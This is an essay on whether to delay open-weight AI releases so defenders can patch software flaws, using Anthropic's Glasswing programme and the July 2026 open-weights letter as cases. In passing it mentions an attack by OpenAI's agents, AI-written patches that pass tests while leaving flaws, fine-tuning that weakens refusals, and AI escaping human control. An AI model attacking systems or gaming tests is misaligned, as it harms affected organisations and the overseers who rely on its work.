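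There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release for a limited time, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices. If a defence takes D months to build, a forecast comes F months before the capability, open models follow L months after it, and further delays add S months, people are exposed for

D − (F + L + S) months.

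For example, suppose a group of hospitals needs 12 months to replace vulnerable equipment. With a forecast three months ahead, a lag of five months and an extra delay of one month, the hospitals would have nine months to prepare and would be exposed for three. Another month of delay would reduce that exposure as much as replacing the equipment a month faster. But governments and developers have to secure a delay again for each new capability, while better equipment may also protect the hospitals against the next one.

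Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Open-weight models now match closed models' hacking skills after about four to seven months, though most of them need more than a gaming chip. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the defences too hard to build, to prevent great damage. The argument also covers only misuse. The buffer offers little protection against AI systems that escape human control, a problem people have no experience with.

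*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. It argues that limiting the spread becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. It recommends adaptation as a complement to limits.

Their framework covers measures to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy their effects. Against ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, police could arrest gangs before they strike, and a hospital could install security updates and keep backups offline so that it recovers from an attack in a day rather than a month. Backups would work equally well whichever AI model the criminals had used, and the hospital wouldn't need to know anything about AI.

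### Software flaws as a test

Defenders have already had one adaptation buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, for vulnerabilities. The buffer lasted four or five months, until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that as of November 2, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's (2026) own dashboard lists 629 patched flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the dashboard includes every flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer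 replied to the report, while Garrity counted only those with the ledger's narrower "fixed" status. About 400 of the 4,866 may therefore already have a patch.

| Count | Early September 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

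According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), fewer than one in ten of the possible flaws had reached a maintainer by September. GLM-5.3 was already public by then, so for open-source software, at least, the buffer ended with most of the work undone.

The November figures look worse than they are, partly because more than half of the unfixed reports were new since September and maintainers had had little time to deal with them. The picture also depends heavily on which count is used. In those two months the ledger gained only 15 fixes, while the dashboard gained 208 patches. Even by the dashboard's count, though, only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch.

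An unfixed flaw is not always a serious danger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Claude also seems to overstate the danger. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but these figures are fairly reassuring. They would be less reassuring if attackers were only beginning to use models that can exploit such flaws cheaply.

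### Small organisations as laggards in defence

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but somebody still has to check each report, write a patch, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* identifies human capacity for this work as the bottleneck.

Large companies have more capacity to fix flaws. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. The public ledger leaves out what such companies fix in their own products, so it understates what Glasswing has achieved. The ledger also covers the kind of software whose maintainers are least likely to have a security team.

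Daniel Stenberg maintains cURL, a free tool for transferring data that a huge number of programs use. He received 45 reports from Anthropic. By November 6 he had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. False reports take up time that he could spend on real flaws. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for everything, so that figure doesn't describe what every maintainer receives.

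Verifying flaws before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. Cornelißen runs a service that sends maintainers a finding only after verifying it and preparing a proof they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That rate is much higher than Glasswing's, though the service is tiny and Cornelißen is describing his own work.

Maintainers can't yet rely on AI to write the patches without supervision. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Newer models may do better, but maintainers still need the skill to tell a sound patch from one that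 only passes the tests.

Anthropic reorganised access to its bug-finding models into three tiers in October to help more defenders, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. A hospital with two IT staff would gain little from this change, because it already has more updates than it can install. It would gain more from suppliers that update their products automatically, and from governments or large software users that pay maintainers to work through bug reports.

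The skills needed for defence are therefore concentrated, much like the skills needed to make AI safe. If each organisation has to prepare its own defences, the least prepared will remain exposed long after the buffer ends.

### The case for open weights

Restricting open weights would also do harm. In July 2026, 25 American technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter warning policymakers against "premature restrictions". *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the original signatories. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

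Research is perhaps the clearest benefit of open weights. Seth and colleagues could show that medical training weakens refusals, and then repair the damage, because they had Llama's weights. CAISI could test a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai. By contrast, when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. If developers alone could examine the most capable models, outsiders would have to trust the developers' accounts.

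Open weights also let a small company build a product without training its own model or paying whatever a few suppliers charge. The economic value is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and relied on related evidence, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to countries' GDP in the long run. That is a large benefit, but AI models may not bring a similar one.

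A downloaded model also can't be taken away. When US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, a hospital in France that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have been unaffected. Governments outside the United States and China have reason to want this independence, since either country could cut off access during a dispute.

The July letter also disputes that closed models are safer. As 杨 reports in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, it argues that attackers can break into closed models, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. It adds that relying on a few such models makes these risks worse. The attack by OpenAI's agents was a failure of this kind. But a company can switch off its own agents, and no one can do that for every copy of a published model.

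Companies that sell closed models would profit from rules that removed cheaper rivals, and they also have much of the expertise governments rely on to write such rules. A threshold that fell just below the best open models would deserve suspicion. The letter's signatories have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. OpenAI also signed the letter, which makes it harder to treat the dispute as one between open and closed companies.

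Enforcement might also become oppressive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Governments that wanted to stop people from copying AI models would have to monitor private computers and communications, and would probably still fail.

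These are strong arguments against a permanent ban on capable open models. They are weaker against a delay of a few months, which would set researchers and small companies back somewhat but still leave them with the model. They also do little to justify releasing a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen, because cheaper software and independence from American suppliers would not make up for a pandemic. The letter objects to "premature" restrictions without specifying what evidence would make a restriction timely.

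### Evidence that would favour each strategy

For hacking, the most useful figure would be the time from when an AI system finds a flaw to when most users have installed the patch. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, even if few users have installed it. If defenders got patches for most serious flaws widely installed within four months, they would usually finish before open models caught up, and the case for restricting those models would be much weaker. If this took a year and more staff made little difference, delaying those models longer would be worth more.

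Police and security companies could record which model criminals used whenever they can establish it. Delaying new open-weight models would probably prevent some harm if most serious attacks relied on a few recent ones, but it would prevent little if attackers mostly used stolen accounts on hosted models or older open models that are already widely available. Platforms that host open models for download could also track how soon a model they remove reappears elsewhere and how many people then download it.

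In biology, controlled trials using harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones could test whether an open-weight model with its safeguards removed helps novices complete difficult laboratory steps. If the model helped a lot, that would be a reason to withhold its weights, because vaccines and disease monitoring take years to prepare and one mistake could kill millions. If novices failed at the practical work even with its help, governments could put more effort into defences that also work against natural outbreaks.

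A delay is worth much less if nobody uses the time to build defences. A government that asks developers to hold back a model for six months should be able to name the defences it expects to finish in that time, and should publish afterwards whether it finished them.
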